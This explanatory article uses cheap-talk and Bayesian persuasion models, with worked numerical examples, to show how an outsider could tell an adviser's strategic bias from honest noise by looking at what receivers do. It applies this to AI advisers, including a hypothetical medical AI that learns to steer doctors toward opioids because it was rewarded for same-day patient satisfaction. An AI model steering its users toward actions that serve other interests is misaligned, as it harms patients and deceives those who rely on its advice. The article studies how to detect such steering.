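# Telling strategic bias from noise in AI advice by how its receivers act

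## What is biased advice, what is noisy advice, and what data could tell them apart?

Advice is information that one party gives to another who has a decision to make. Economists call the first the adviser or sender and the second the receiver, and since the early 1980s they have modeled what happens when the two want different things. An adviser with no agenda can still mislead by being wrong. People who rely on experts, and now on AI systems, encounter both problems. An outsider often sees only what receivers did after hearing the advice, and the question is how well the outsider can tell from those actions which problem the advice had.

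Suppose an AI system reads the record of a patient with chronic back pain and recommends a long-acting opioid. The doctor prescribes it, but the patient would have done better with physiotherapy. One explanation is that the system recommended the opioid because whoever controls it gains when doctors prescribe the drug. Another is that it erred at random, and a second run on the same record might well have recommended physiotherapy. A third is that the system leans towards opioids for no strategic reason, for example because the studies it learned from overstated the drug's benefits.

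Steering of this kind has happened with simpler software. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that makes medical records software, admitted to a kickback scheme aimed at increasing opioid prescriptions. The company had solicited and received nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to create an alert that prompted doctors to prescribe extended-release opioids, according to the law firm Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020). The aim was the two companies' rather than the software's, but that makes no difference to a doctor who sees the alert.

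### Two meanings of "bias"

The first explanation is *strategic bias*, in which the adviser distorts its advice because it prefers different actions than the receiver would, given the same facts. The second is *noise*, inaccuracy in the adviser's information or message that serves no aim of the adviser. The third is *systematic error*, which leans one way but also serves no aim. It is the hardest to classify because statisticians call any nonzero average error "bias", a usage that doesn't distinguish systematic error from strategic bias.

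Suppose an adviser reports a number between 0 and 1, such as the right dose of a drug as a fraction of the maximum dose. The right dose is 0.4, and in three attempts the adviser reports 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The average report is 0.6, so the statistical bias is 0.2. The average squared error is about 0.047, which is the sum of the squared bias (0.04) and the variance of the reports around their own average (about 0.007). Most of the error therefore comes from the reports being consistently too high, but the calculation doesn't show why they are.

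Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this split to language models. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times, measure how much of its error is bias and how much is variance, and describe the bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong goal". But their measurement doesn't show that a goal caused the error. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times out of 30, all of its error on that question is bias, even though the most likely cause is a false belief about chemistry. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the average gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and the one its developers intended. They believe the second gap played no meaningful part in their tasks. So the bias they measured is mostly the kind an honest but mistaken adviser would show.

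In a trained system, strategic bias can be hard to distinguish from systematic error. A developer with no commercial motive might reward an AI adviser for how satisfied patients feel on the day of the visit, and opioids might score well on that measure. If training succeeds, the system will recommend opioids even where its own information favours physiotherapy. That fits the definition of strategic bias, although nobody intended it. If the same system had only learned inflated figures about the drug, it would be in systematic error. In principle, two experiments could separate the cases. A mistaken adviser would change its recommendation if given the correct facts about the patient and the drug, while a steering adviser would change it if its reward no longer depended on the prescription. Analysts can seldom run either experiment, so they rely heavily on what they can infer from ordinary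 records.

The remedy for bad advice depends on whether the cause is noise, systematic error or strategic bias. Better information reduces noise, and sometimes more answers from the same source are enough. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. Systematic error also calls for better information, but it has to come from a different source, because asking the same mistaken source again only repeats the mistake. Strategic bias calls for a change in the adviser's goals or in who pays for the advice; better medical data, for example, would not have fixed Practice Fusion's alert.

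An adviser with some strategic bias can still be worth using. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats an AI system's values and its accuracy as separate quantities, with the user unsure of both. People hand investment decisions to advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more. Weighing bias against inaccuracy requires some idea of how much of each is present, and users of AI systems may not have one. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) observes that users of an opaque system trained under imperfect objectives may be unable to tell whether a recommendation is noisy, systematically biased or actively harmful. The paper uses this observation to motivate its model of how to act on such advice, and does not set out to prove it.

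### The game between adviser and receiver

Predicting what each kind of adviser would lead people to do requires a model of the exchange. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who advises a judge. The *state* is the fact that determines which action is best for the receiver, in this case whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Both parties start from the same *prior*, a belief that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor then runs an investigation, and its result, which either flags the defendant as guilty or clears him, is the *message* (or signal). After seeing the result, the judge revises her belief to form her *posterior* and takes an *action*, to convict or acquit. Both then receive their *payoffs*. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, while the prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for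 an acquittal, whatever the truth. This difference in payoffs makes him a strategically biased adviser.

What the judge can learn depends on the *information structure*, the rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example the investigation flags every guilty defendant and also flags an innocent one with probability 3/7, a figure they derive as the prosecutor's best choice. Out of 100 defendants, that yields:

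| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior. The judge takes the probability of a flag if the defendant is guilty, multiplies it by the prior probability of guilt, and divides by the overall probability of a flag:

P(guilty | flagged) = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

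A cleared defendant is certainly innocent, so the posterior probability of guilt after that message is 0. At 0.5 the judge is indifferent between the verdicts, and by assumption she then chooses the one the prosecutor prefers. She convicts 60 defendants in 100 while knowing that only 30 are guilty. She would do the same if the reports came from an honest laboratory whose poor test had these error rates.

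The prosecutor in this story commits to his investigation beforehand, the judge knows how it works, and he must report the result truthfully. This is called *Bayesian persuasion*. In the older model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the adviser makes no such commitment. He learns the state first and then says whatever he likes, without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it. Economists call this *cheap talk*. The adviser who reports a number between 0 and 1 fits this model once he has a stake in the answer. Suppose the receiver wants an action equal to the true number and the adviser wants an action 0.1 higher. When the truth is 0.4, the receiver would choose 0.4 but the adviser would have her choose 0.5, so a receiver who knows about his stake will not simply believe a report of 0.5.

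An AI adviser could fit either description. Its developer fixes its behaviour before anyone uses it, which looks like commitment. But the persuasion model also requires users to know the rule the adviser follows, and they may not know it.

### What unlimited data would settle

An analyst with records of what receivers did may be unable to tell which kind of adviser they had, because there are too few records or because the records are of the wrong type. Collecting more records over time solves the first problem but not the second, which is the subject of the theory of *identification*. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the concept in econometrics, starts from everything one could learn from unlimited amounts of the type of data one has. The data identify a quantity if, under the stated assumptions, that knowledge leaves only one possible value for it. Two explanations are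 *observationally equivalent* when they imply the same distribution of the data, which is how *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) defines the term for the statistical structures behind data.

One of Lewbel's examples is the effect of a treatment, illustrated here with invented numbers. In a very large group of patients, 70 percent of those who took a drug recovered, compared with 50 percent of those who did not take it. If a coin flip decided who took the drug, the two groups were alike beforehand and the drug raised the recovery rate by 20 points. If patients chose for themselves, the drug may have had that same effect, or it may have done nothing while healthier patients chose to take it. Both explanations fit the same recovery rates, so data on more patients would not distinguish them. Knowing that a coin flip decided who took the drug would distinguish them, but the recovery rates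 don't show how that was decided.

Whether receivers' actions can reveal strategic bias depends on what the analyst has recorded and what she is willing to assume. She must distinguish an adviser that steered receivers from one that was inaccurate.

### From bare actions to varied incentives

The poorest record contains only the *action distribution*: how often receivers took each action, without regard to the state. Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024), in *Revealed Information*, argue that this is what analysts typically have. Their example is a judge who decides on bail. An analyst can count how often the judge grants it, but rarely knows how often he grants it to defendants who would reoffend and how often to those who would not. (A defendant who stays in jail gets no chance to show which he was.)

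Such counts can still test assumptions about the judge, though they provide little evidence about whoever advised her. In the prosecutor's case, the judge convicts only when her posterior is at least 0.5, and her posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, so she can convict at most 60 percent of defendants. No information, honest or slanted, could lead a judge with that prior and those payoffs to convict 70 percent. But the test requires the analyst to know the judge's prior and payoffs. As Doval and colleagues point out, an analyst who is free to choose both can explain any rate by supposing that the judge never cared which action she took.

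A richer record also includes the state, so it shows how often receivers took each action in each state, which is called the *state-conditional action distribution*. The analyst can then work backwards from actions to beliefs. In the prosecutor's case, she would find 30 guilty and 30 innocent people among 60 convicts, and conclude that the judge's belief in guilt is 0.5 when he convicts. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2025) calls this belief the revealed posterior and uses it to test for the presence of a persuading sender. The sender may be hidden, known only through his influence on what the receiver does. However, the analyst must know the prior and the receiver's payoffs, and someone must have established the truth in each case, which is very difficult for criminal trials.

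Other records pair actions with messages. Software makes these easy to collect, since a hospital system can log each recommendation next to the doctor's order. If the system recommended an opioid for 80 of 100 patients and doctors prescribed it to 50 of those 80, the doctors were discounting the advice. This shows what they thought of the adviser, but they may have been wrong. Without the states, the log has a further gap. *Detecting Sponsored Recommendations* (2015) illustrates it with a website that recommends products but, with some fixed probability, shows an item from a small pool of paid advertisements instead of a genuine recommendation. The paper's detection method works only if enough of the advertisements fail to please users. If every paid item pleased the person who saw it, nothing would distinguish the paid recommendations from the genuine ones.

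The most informative data show what happens when the stakes change. One way to collect such data is to vary the receiver's decision problem. Doval and colleagues show when a single information structure can explain a person's choices across several problems, and Mensch's test also uses choices from several menus of actions. An honest instrument with fixed error rates supplies the same information whatever the receiver is deciding, whereas a strategic adviser has reason to tailor it. Information that differs across problems does not prove that the adviser is strategic, though, because receivers also pay closer attention when more is at stake, which changes what they know.

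The other version varies the adviser's own incentives. Lewbel recounts a precedent from economics in which Philip Wright, in 1915, recognised that figures that seemed to show demand for pig iron rising with its price had instead traced out a supply curve, because demand had shifted while supply stayed fixed. A payment from a drug company can similarly help reveal steering if it changes what the adviser gains from a prescription but not the adviser's medical knowledge. Neither noise nor systematic error would then make the recommendations shift when the money arrives, so a shift towards the drug points to steering. The inference fails if incentives and knowledge change together, for example if the company that began to pay had also just given the adviser a new trial of its drug.

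## How do receivers act when the adviser is strategically biased?

In the first case, the adviser reports a number between 0 and 1. The true number is ω, and the receiver chooses an action a. Before any advice, every value of ω is equally likely, so the receiver's prior mean is 0.5. Her loss is (a − ω)², the squared distance between her action and the truth. The adviser's loss is (a − ω − b)², so he wants her action to be b above the truth. Here b is his strategic bias, set to 0.12 in the worked example. Both parties know b, but only the adviser learns ω.

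This is the simplest version of the cheap-talk model that *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced. The paper predicts behaviour by looking for *equilibria*, pairs of strategies in which neither party could do better by changing only their own. With a squared loss, the receiver's best action after any message is the average value of ω given that message. If she learns only that ω lies between 0.2 and 0.6, she chooses 0.4.

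### Why full honesty unravels

If the receiver believed the adviser's reports, she would choose 0.4 when he truthfully reported that ω is 0.4. He wants her to choose 0.52, so he would report 0.52 instead. She knows his bias and might subtract 0.12 from everything he says, but then he would say 0.64. Whatever discount she applies, he can add it back along with his 0.12. The same problem arises in any language he uses, because a code that let her work out ω exactly would also let him send the message that belongs to ω + 0.12.

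Vaguer advice can survive because it makes small exaggerations impossible. Suppose the adviser's messages can lead the receiver to only two actions. He prefers the higher one whenever his favourite action, ω + b, is above the midpoint between them. So he steers her to the lower action when ω is below some cut-off and to the higher one when ω is above it. The same argument applies to any pair of neighbouring actions, so the states that share a message form an interval.

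It also follows that the actions can't be close together. The higher action is an average of states above the cut-off and the lower action an average of states below it. But the cut-off lies b below the midpoint between the actions, so the lower action is at least b below the midpoint, and the two actions are at least 2b apart. With b at 0.12 the gap is at least 0.24, which leaves room for five actions at most between 0 and 1. (The exact number turns out to be two.)

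Crawford and Sobel write that the adviser "introduces noise into his signal" by reporting, in effect, only which interval the truth is in. This makes bias harder to tell from noise, because a strategic adviser facing a receiver who understands him ends up being vague. His advice may still look precise, since he could name a number picked at random from the right interval, to three decimal places, but the receiver would learn only the interval.

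### How many intervals there can be

Let r, s and t be three neighbouring boundaries, in ascending order. The receiver takes the midpoint of whichever interval she hears about, so her two actions are (r + s)/2 and (s + t)/2. An adviser who sees a state exactly at s must be indifferent between them, which means that his favourite action is halfway between the two:

s + b = (r + 2s + t)/4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

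t − s = (s − r) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, their lengths must add up to 1:

N × L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

L has to be positive, so an equilibrium with N intervals requires 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With quadratic losses, an adviser who would not gain by switching to a neighbouring message would not gain by switching to a more distant one either, as *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) notes in its proof of the same recursion. Crawford and Sobel proved that interval equilibria exist under much more general preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof but showed with a corrected one that the theorem holds.

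For b = 0.12, two intervals give 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.12 = 0.48, which is below 1, but three give 1.44, so there are at most two. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the upper has length 0.74. The receiver chooses 0.13 after the low message and 0.63 after the high one. As a check, an adviser who sees 0.26 wants 0.38, which is halfway between 0.13 and 0.63.

The low interval is shorter because the adviser is biased toward high actions. He has little reason to claim falsely that the number is low, so the receiver can take a low message fairly literally. A high message is less informative. For example, when ω is 0.4, the adviser wants an action of 0.52. He sends the high message because the receiver then chooses 0.63, which is much closer to 0.52 than the 0.13 she would choose after a low message. Her action is 0.23 above the truth.

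The table gives the equilibrium with the most intervals for several values of b.

| Bias b | Intervals | Receiver's actions | Variance of actions | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | every value from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.14, 0.26, 0.42, 0.63, 0.87 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.070 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.007, 0.18, 0.673 | 0.057 | 0.026 |
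| 0.12 | 2 | 0.13, 0.63 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.05, 0.55 | 0.023 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.083 |

Even a bias of 0.01 reduces the receiver's possible actions from a continuum to seven. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, show that as the bias grows, the adviser loses the fourth message at 1/24, the third at 1/12 and the second at 1/4. In their example, a regional manager advises headquarters on how much capacity to build and gains from running a larger division. Once the capacity she prefers exceeds what headquarters prefers by more than a quarter of the range, headquarters would not believe any advice she gave.

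### Why the average action stays at 0.5

Newcomers tend to expect that upward-biased advice will make receivers act too high on average. If the receiver is Bayesian, meaning that she updates by Bayes' rule with a correct prior and a correct understanding of the adviser's strategy, it does not. After each message her action equals the average of ω given that message. The average of those averages, weighted by how often each message arrives, is the overall average of ω:

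E[a] = E[E(ω | message)] = E[ω] = 0.5

In the worked example that is 0.26 × 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.63 = 0.0338 + 0.4662 = 0.5. Nothing in the argument refers to b, or to why the message was informative or uninformative. The receiver still makes mistakes. She chooses 0.63 when the truth is 0.4, and also when it is 0.9. But her overshoots and undershoots cancel within each interval. An analyst who computed the average action and found it equal to the prior mean would have learned nothing about the adviser's bias. (A credulous receiver, who took inflated reports at face value, would act too high on average.)

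The adviser wanted an average action of 0.62, and wanting it increases his own loss. Because a − ω averages zero, his expected loss is the receiver's expected loss plus b², or 0.0352 + 0.0144 = 0.0496. If he could have committed to telling the truth, his expected loss would have been only 0.0144.

Bias does change the shape of the distribution. The variance of the state splits into the variance of the receiver's actions and her average squared error:

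Var(ω) = Var(a) + E[(ω − a)²]

The left-hand side, the variance of the state, is 1/12, or about 0.083. With full information, the error is zero and the actions vary as much as the state does. When b is 0.12, the two actions are 0.5 apart and have probabilities 0.26 and 0.74, so their variance is 0.26 × 0.74 × 0.25, or about 0.048. The remaining 0.035 is the receiver's error.

This is a special case of a general constraint. Curello and Sinander (2024) report in *The comparative statics of persuasion* that some signal can produce a given distribution of the posterior mean if and only if that distribution is a *mean-preserving contraction* of the prior, meaning that it has the same average and is no more spread out. They credit this result to Anton Kolotilin. In the number example, the action is the posterior mean, so no adviser can move the average of a Bayesian receiver's actions away from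 0.5 or raise their variance above 0.083.

### Equilibria with less information, or none

The condition 2N(N − 1)b < 1 limits the number of intervals but doesn't determine it. When b is 0.01, there are seven interval equilibria, one for each number of intervals from one to seven. The one-interval case is a *babbling equilibrium*, which *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines as one in which the adviser's message does not depend on what he knows and the receiver's action does not depend on the message. It is stable because the adviser has no reason to be informative if the receiver ignores him, and she has no reason to listen if his message is uninformative.

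Babbling is an equilibrium whatever the bias, including zero. A record in which receivers always choose 0.5 could therefore come from an adviser with a bias of 0.3, who could never have been believed, or from an unbiased adviser to whom nobody listens. With two or more intervals, the analyst can learn more about the bias from the positions of the actions, at least if the model is right. Suppose an adviser with b = 0.04 is in an equilibrium with two intervals, although four are possible. The intervals have lengths 0.42 and 0.58, and the receivers choose 0.21 and 0.71. With b = 0.12, they would also choose two actions, but these would be 0.13 and 0.63.

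Theorists usually assume that the parties reach the equilibrium with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that both parties prefer it before the adviser has learned the state. Jain and Roy also use a criterion from Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel, which rejects an equilibrium if the adviser who sees the lowest possible state would rather the receiver knew it. When b = 0.12 and ω = 0, the adviser wants the receiver to choose 0.12. Under babbling she chooses 0.5 and he loses 0.38² = 0.144. If she knew the state, she would choose 0 and he would lose only 0.12² = 0.014, so the criterion rejects the babbling equilibrium. In the two-interval equilibrium she chooses 0.13, which is almost exactly what he wants, so he would not rather she knew the state and the criterion does not reject it.

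That is a good reason to think babbling is implausible when the parties can reach something better. Babbling is still possible, though, and Jain and Roy say that their results fail if the parties babble at the points that matter. People who have been misled by an adviser may well stop listening to him, even if some of his advice would be useful.

### The prosecutor who commits

The prosecutor, unlike the number adviser, commits to an investigation before he knows the truth. His best investigation gets 60 percent of defendants convicted, although only 30 percent are guilty and the judge convicts only if her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5.

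Suppose the investigation flags every guilty defendant and flags an innocent one with probability q. The judge's posterior after a flag is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7q), and the share of defendants flagged is 0.3 + 0.7q. With q = 0, the investigation reveals the truth and she convicts 30 percent. With q = 0.2, her posterior after a flag is 0.68 and she convicts 44 percent. She is more confident than she needs to be to convict, so the prosecutor can let the investigation flag more innocent people until q reaches 3/7. At q = 0.5, her posterior after a flag would be 0.46, and she would acquit everyone.

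No cleverer investigation does better, because 60 percent is the ceiling that the judge's prior and threshold set for any information at all.

At the prosecutor's optimum, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting the defendants she convicts. Half of them are guilty, so acquitting them all would give her the same number of just verdicts. The investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate overall. She would be right 70 percent of the time if she acquitted everyone without it, and she is still right 70 percent of the time with it, because she correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones in every 100.

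When she is exactly indifferent, she convicts only because she is assumed to resolve ties in the prosecutor's favour. A prosecutor who didn't want to rely on that assumption could set q at 0.42, which would raise her posterior to about 0.505, and she would still convict 59.4 percent of the time.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the pattern is general. Suppose the adviser gains from persuasion and designs the information optimally, and the receiver has finitely many actions. Then, except in some knife-edge cases, whenever his information leaves her uncertain of the state, it also leaves her indifferent between two actions. If she strictly preferred the action he wanted, he could get her to take it more often by making her slightly less confident each time. They also show that whenever the receiver takes the action the adviser likes least, she is certain that it is right. The judge, for example,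 never acquits a guilty defendant, because the prosecutor could have obtained a conviction instead.

The prosecutor's success depends heavily on commitment. If he could learn the truth and then say whatever he liked, he would make the statement that got the most convictions in every case. That statement would carry no information, so the judge would fall back on her prior and acquit everyone.

| How the prosecutor communicates | Defendants convicted | Just verdicts |
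|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0% | 70% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 100% |
| Committed investigation of his choice | 60% | 70% |

The judge's average belief in guilt must be 0.3 in every row, but her conviction rate goes from 0 to 60 percent. The average action stays the same for the receiver who picks a number because her action moves one for one with her posterior mean. The judge instead switches from acquitting to convicting when her posterior crosses 0.5, and an adviser who controls her information can exploit that threshold.

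For the number adviser, commitment has the opposite effect. His expected loss is the receiver's expected squared error plus b², and he cannot change b². If he could commit to a reporting rule, he would choose full honesty, because it minimises her error. Her actions would then be spread evenly from 0 to 1, as if he had no bias.

### What the two models leave in the records

Under cheap talk, the receiver takes only a few distinct actions even when the underlying facts vary continuously. When there are at least three actions, the gaps between them widen in the direction of the bias. In the uniform-quadratic model, each gap is 4b larger than the last, where b is the size of the bias, so with b = 0.04 the gaps are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.41. An analyst who was certain that this model held could infer both the size and the direction of the bias from the actions alone. This requires a receiver who can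 choose any number, since a judge who can only convict or acquit will take at most two actions whoever advises her.

*Noisy talk* adds communication errors to the same kind of game, so strategic bias and noise occur together. The equilibria still divide the states into intervals, and for almost every level of bias, a small enough amount of noise can make the parties better off.

Under persuasion, the receiver's beliefs bunch at the points where she is indifferent between actions, and she is certain when she takes the action the adviser likes least. In the prosecutor's case, 60 of every 100 posteriors of guilt are exactly 0.5 and the other 40 are 0. An analyst couldn't see this pattern from a count of convictions, but could see it in records that include the true state if they also knew the judge's threshold.

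In cheap talk, the receiver strictly prefers the action she takes, and the adviser is indifferent only when the state falls exactly on a boundary. In the persuasion model, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting every time she convicts.

The models also differ in what uninformative advice implies about the adviser's bias. In Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model, advice becomes more informative, in a definite sense, as the parties' preferences become more similar, provided they coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals. Less informative advice is then some evidence of a larger conflict. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that with commitment, bringing the parties' preferences closer together can reduce how much the adviser communicates. An analyst who doesn't know which game the parties were playing therefore can't safely infer the size of the bias from how little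 the receiver learned.

### Which model fits an AI adviser?

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, argue for modelling AI advice as cheap talk, because a language model gives its advice after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a reporting policy that outsiders can verify. They use cheap talk as a benchmark, although the systems they tested revealed far more information than any cheap-talk equilibrium allows.

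Kamenica and Gentzkow, however, list settings in which commitment is a reasonable approximation, such as drug trials, where researchers must register the design before collecting data, and rating agencies that adopt a fixed scoring procedure. A regulator-approved diagnostic system with published error rates and a ban on unannounced changes seems similar, because doctors can find out what rule it follows. If the developer also preferred one diagnosis to another, persuasion would be the right model, and the evidence to look for would be doctors whom the system leaves only just willing to act.

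A general-purpose chatbot is further from that. Its developer can change it overnight, and users seldom know how often it errs in each direction. Cheap talk seems the better default, but it doesn't fit perfectly either, because it assumes there is no penalty for lying. Developers train many chatbots to avoid false statements, which works somewhat like such a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies these penalties, which put an adviser between one who can say anything and one who can withhold information but not lie. In a related model, *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) gives the adviser two kinds of message, one with a penalty for misreporting and one without. As the penalty shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk.

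Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an adviser gains at least as much with full commitment as in any other communication game. The prosecutor's ceiling of 60 percent therefore holds whether or not he can commit, which is useful to someone who can't decide between the models.

Both models assume that the receiver knows what the adviser wants, which may be the assumption that fails most often with AI systems. The doctors who saw Practice Fusion's opioid alert had not been told that a drug company had paid for it, and a doctor who didn't know this had no reason to discount the alert. A doctor who did know would have discounted it. If her dose followed her belief one for one, the alert would not have raised her average prescription in equilibrium.

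## How do receivers act when the adviser is honest but inaccurate?

Suppose now that the adviser and the receiver both want her action to equal the true number ω, but the adviser's instrument is unreliable. With probability q it shows ω, and otherwise it shows a number picked at random between 0 and 1. He can't tell which has happened, so he reports the reading m. The receiver knows q.

Random readings and true numbers are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, so no reading is more suspicious than any other, and each is correct with probability q. If it is correct, ω equals m. If it is random, the receiver has learned nothing and her best guess is the prior mean of 0.5. Her action is the weighted average:

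a = qm + (1 − q)/2

When q is 0.76, the receiver chooses 0.80 after a report of 0.9 and 0.20 after a report of 0.1. The adviser has no reason to distort his report, because his best estimate after seeing the reading is the same as hers.

As m rises from 0 to 1, her action rises from (1 − q)/2 to (1 + q)/2. Her actions are therefore spread evenly over an interval of length q, with mean 0.5 and variance q²/12. Her average squared error is the variance of the state minus the variance of her actions, which is (1 − q²)/12.

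### The same average and spread as under bias

The strategically biased adviser with b = 0.12 left receivers with an average action of 0.5 and a variance of 0.048. An honest adviser produces the same average and variance if q² is 0.577, which makes q about 0.76. The receiver's average squared error is also the same, at 0.035. But under bias she chooses 0.13 about a quarter of the time and 0.63 otherwise, whereas under this kind of noise her actions are spread evenly from 0.12 to 0.88. An analyst could therefore tell the advisers apart by plotting the actions, but not from the mean and variance alone.

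Every level of bias has an honest match of this kind:

| Bias b | Distinct actions under bias | Matching q | Range of actions under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.04 to 0.96 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.5 only |

In the last row, receivers choose 0.5 every time, whether the adviser is too biased to be believed or his instrument's readings are purely random, so their choices no longer differ between bias and noise.

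The even spread comes from this particular type of error, and other types of honest error would produce other patterns. Since readings are spread evenly whatever q is, the spread of the receiver's actions reflects the accuracy she attributes to the adviser, not his actual accuracy. If she thinks q is 0.76 when it is really 0.5, her errors grow but the distribution of her actions stays the same. Receivers often have to guess how noisy advice is, and *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023) studies this problem for parties with a common interest.

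### Why an honest adviser might exaggerate

The pattern also changes if the error happens after the adviser speaks. Suppose he knows ω exactly, but random messages replace 24 percent of his before they reach the receiver. If he reports the truth when ω is 0.8, she allows for the chance of an error and chooses 0.73. He wants her to choose 0.8, so he would rather exaggerate and say 0.89, even though he has no strategic bias.

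Andreas Blume, Oliver Board and Kohei Kawamura point this out in *Noisy talk* and show how the two parties could avoid the problem. The adviser uses only a tiny part of the available messages, as if every genuine report ended in an agreed string of digits. A random message would almost never end that way, so the receiver would recognise it and ignore it. She would then choose ω in 76 percent of cases and 0.5 in the other 24 percent. Her actions would cover the whole range from 0 to 1, with a spike at 0.5, so their distribution would change even though the error rate stayed the same.

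### A judge with a fallible test

The honest counterpart of the prosecutor is a laboratory that tests defendants and doesn't care about the verdict. Suppose its test gives the right answer with probability r, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The judge's prior is still 0.3 and her threshold for convicting 0.5. After a flag, her posterior is

P(guilty | flagged) = 0.3r / (0.3r + 0.7(1 − r))

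It reaches 0.5 when 0.3r is at least 0.7(1 − r), which means that r must be at least 0.7. Innocent defendants outnumber guilty ones by 7 to 3, so a less accurate test would flag more innocent people than guilty ones, and the judge would ignore it and acquit everyone. If r is 0.7 or more, she convicts everyone the test flags, and the conviction rate is

0.3r + 0.7(1 − r) = 0.7 − 0.4r

For every 100 defendants, that gives:

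| Accuracy r | Guilty and flagged | Innocent and flagged | Posterior after a flag | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 18 | 28 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 21 | 0.50 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 14 | 0.63 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 7 | 0.79 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 30 |

Once the test is good enough to use, a better one leads to fewer convictions, because it flags fewer innocent people. The highest rate is 42 percent. The prosecutor got 60 percent, so an analyst who sees 60 percent can rule out a test that errs equally often in both directions. (A test with r below 0.3 does no better. A judge who knew it was usually wrong would read it backwards and convict between 30 and 42 percent.)

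When the share of guilty defendants, g, is below one half, the conviction rate can be at most 2g(1 − g) under symmetric noise and 2g under information of any kind. If g is 0.3, these limits are 42 and 60 percent. Some kinds of information can explain a conviction rate between the two limits, but symmetric noise can't.

### What the 42 percent ceiling assumes

The symmetry of the laboratory's errors matters most. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) describes a test by its probability of being right in each state. For the laboratory, both probabilities are r, whereas the prosecutor's investigation is right about every guilty defendant but only four in seven innocent ones. An honest laboratory determined never to miss a guilty person might accept similar error rates, so the ceiling rules out symmetric noise but not honest advice.

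The analyst must also know the share of guilty defendants. If 60 percent were guilty, a perfect test would produce a 60 percent conviction rate, so that rate would need no further explanation.

The judge's threshold and her understanding of the test matter less when interpreting a conviction rate as high as 60 percent. If 30 percent of defendants are guilty, a test that is right more often than not flags fewer than half of all defendants, so even a judge who convicted everyone it flagged would stay below 50 percent. A rate of 45 percent is harder to interpret, because a judge who overrated a poor test could convict that many.

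People may not weigh tests as Bayes' rule prescribes. In the laboratory experiment in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (2026), subjects knew the probability of a bad event and a signal's rates of false positives and false negatives, and could act to protect themselves after seeing the signal. The amount they were willing to pay for a signal correlated only weakly with its value to them. This is evidence about how people value signals rather than how they act on them, but a judge who can't tell a valuable test from a poor one may well misjudge what a flag means.

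Finally, any other evidence the judge has must also be symmetric. A second, independent test with r at 0.7 wouldn't raise the ceiling. When the two tests disagreed, they would cancel out and leave her estimate of the probability of guilt at 0.3, so she would convict only if both flagged the defendant, which happens 21 percent of the time. A witness who spoke up only against defendants could raise the ceiling.

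### A prosecutor with a careless clerk

So far each adviser has had one fault. Many will have both, and the effects of bias and noise don't simply add up.

*Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) studies an adviser who commits to a reporting rule but communicates over an imperfect channel. In the prosecutor's case, suppose a clerk reverses the result of the investigation with probability e before the judge sees it. The investigation still identifies every guilty defendant, but the judge sees a flag for only a share 1 − e of them. The judge will convict on a flag only if the flagged innocent defendants don't outnumber the flagged guilty ones, so the conviction rate is at most 2 × 0.3 × (1 − e).

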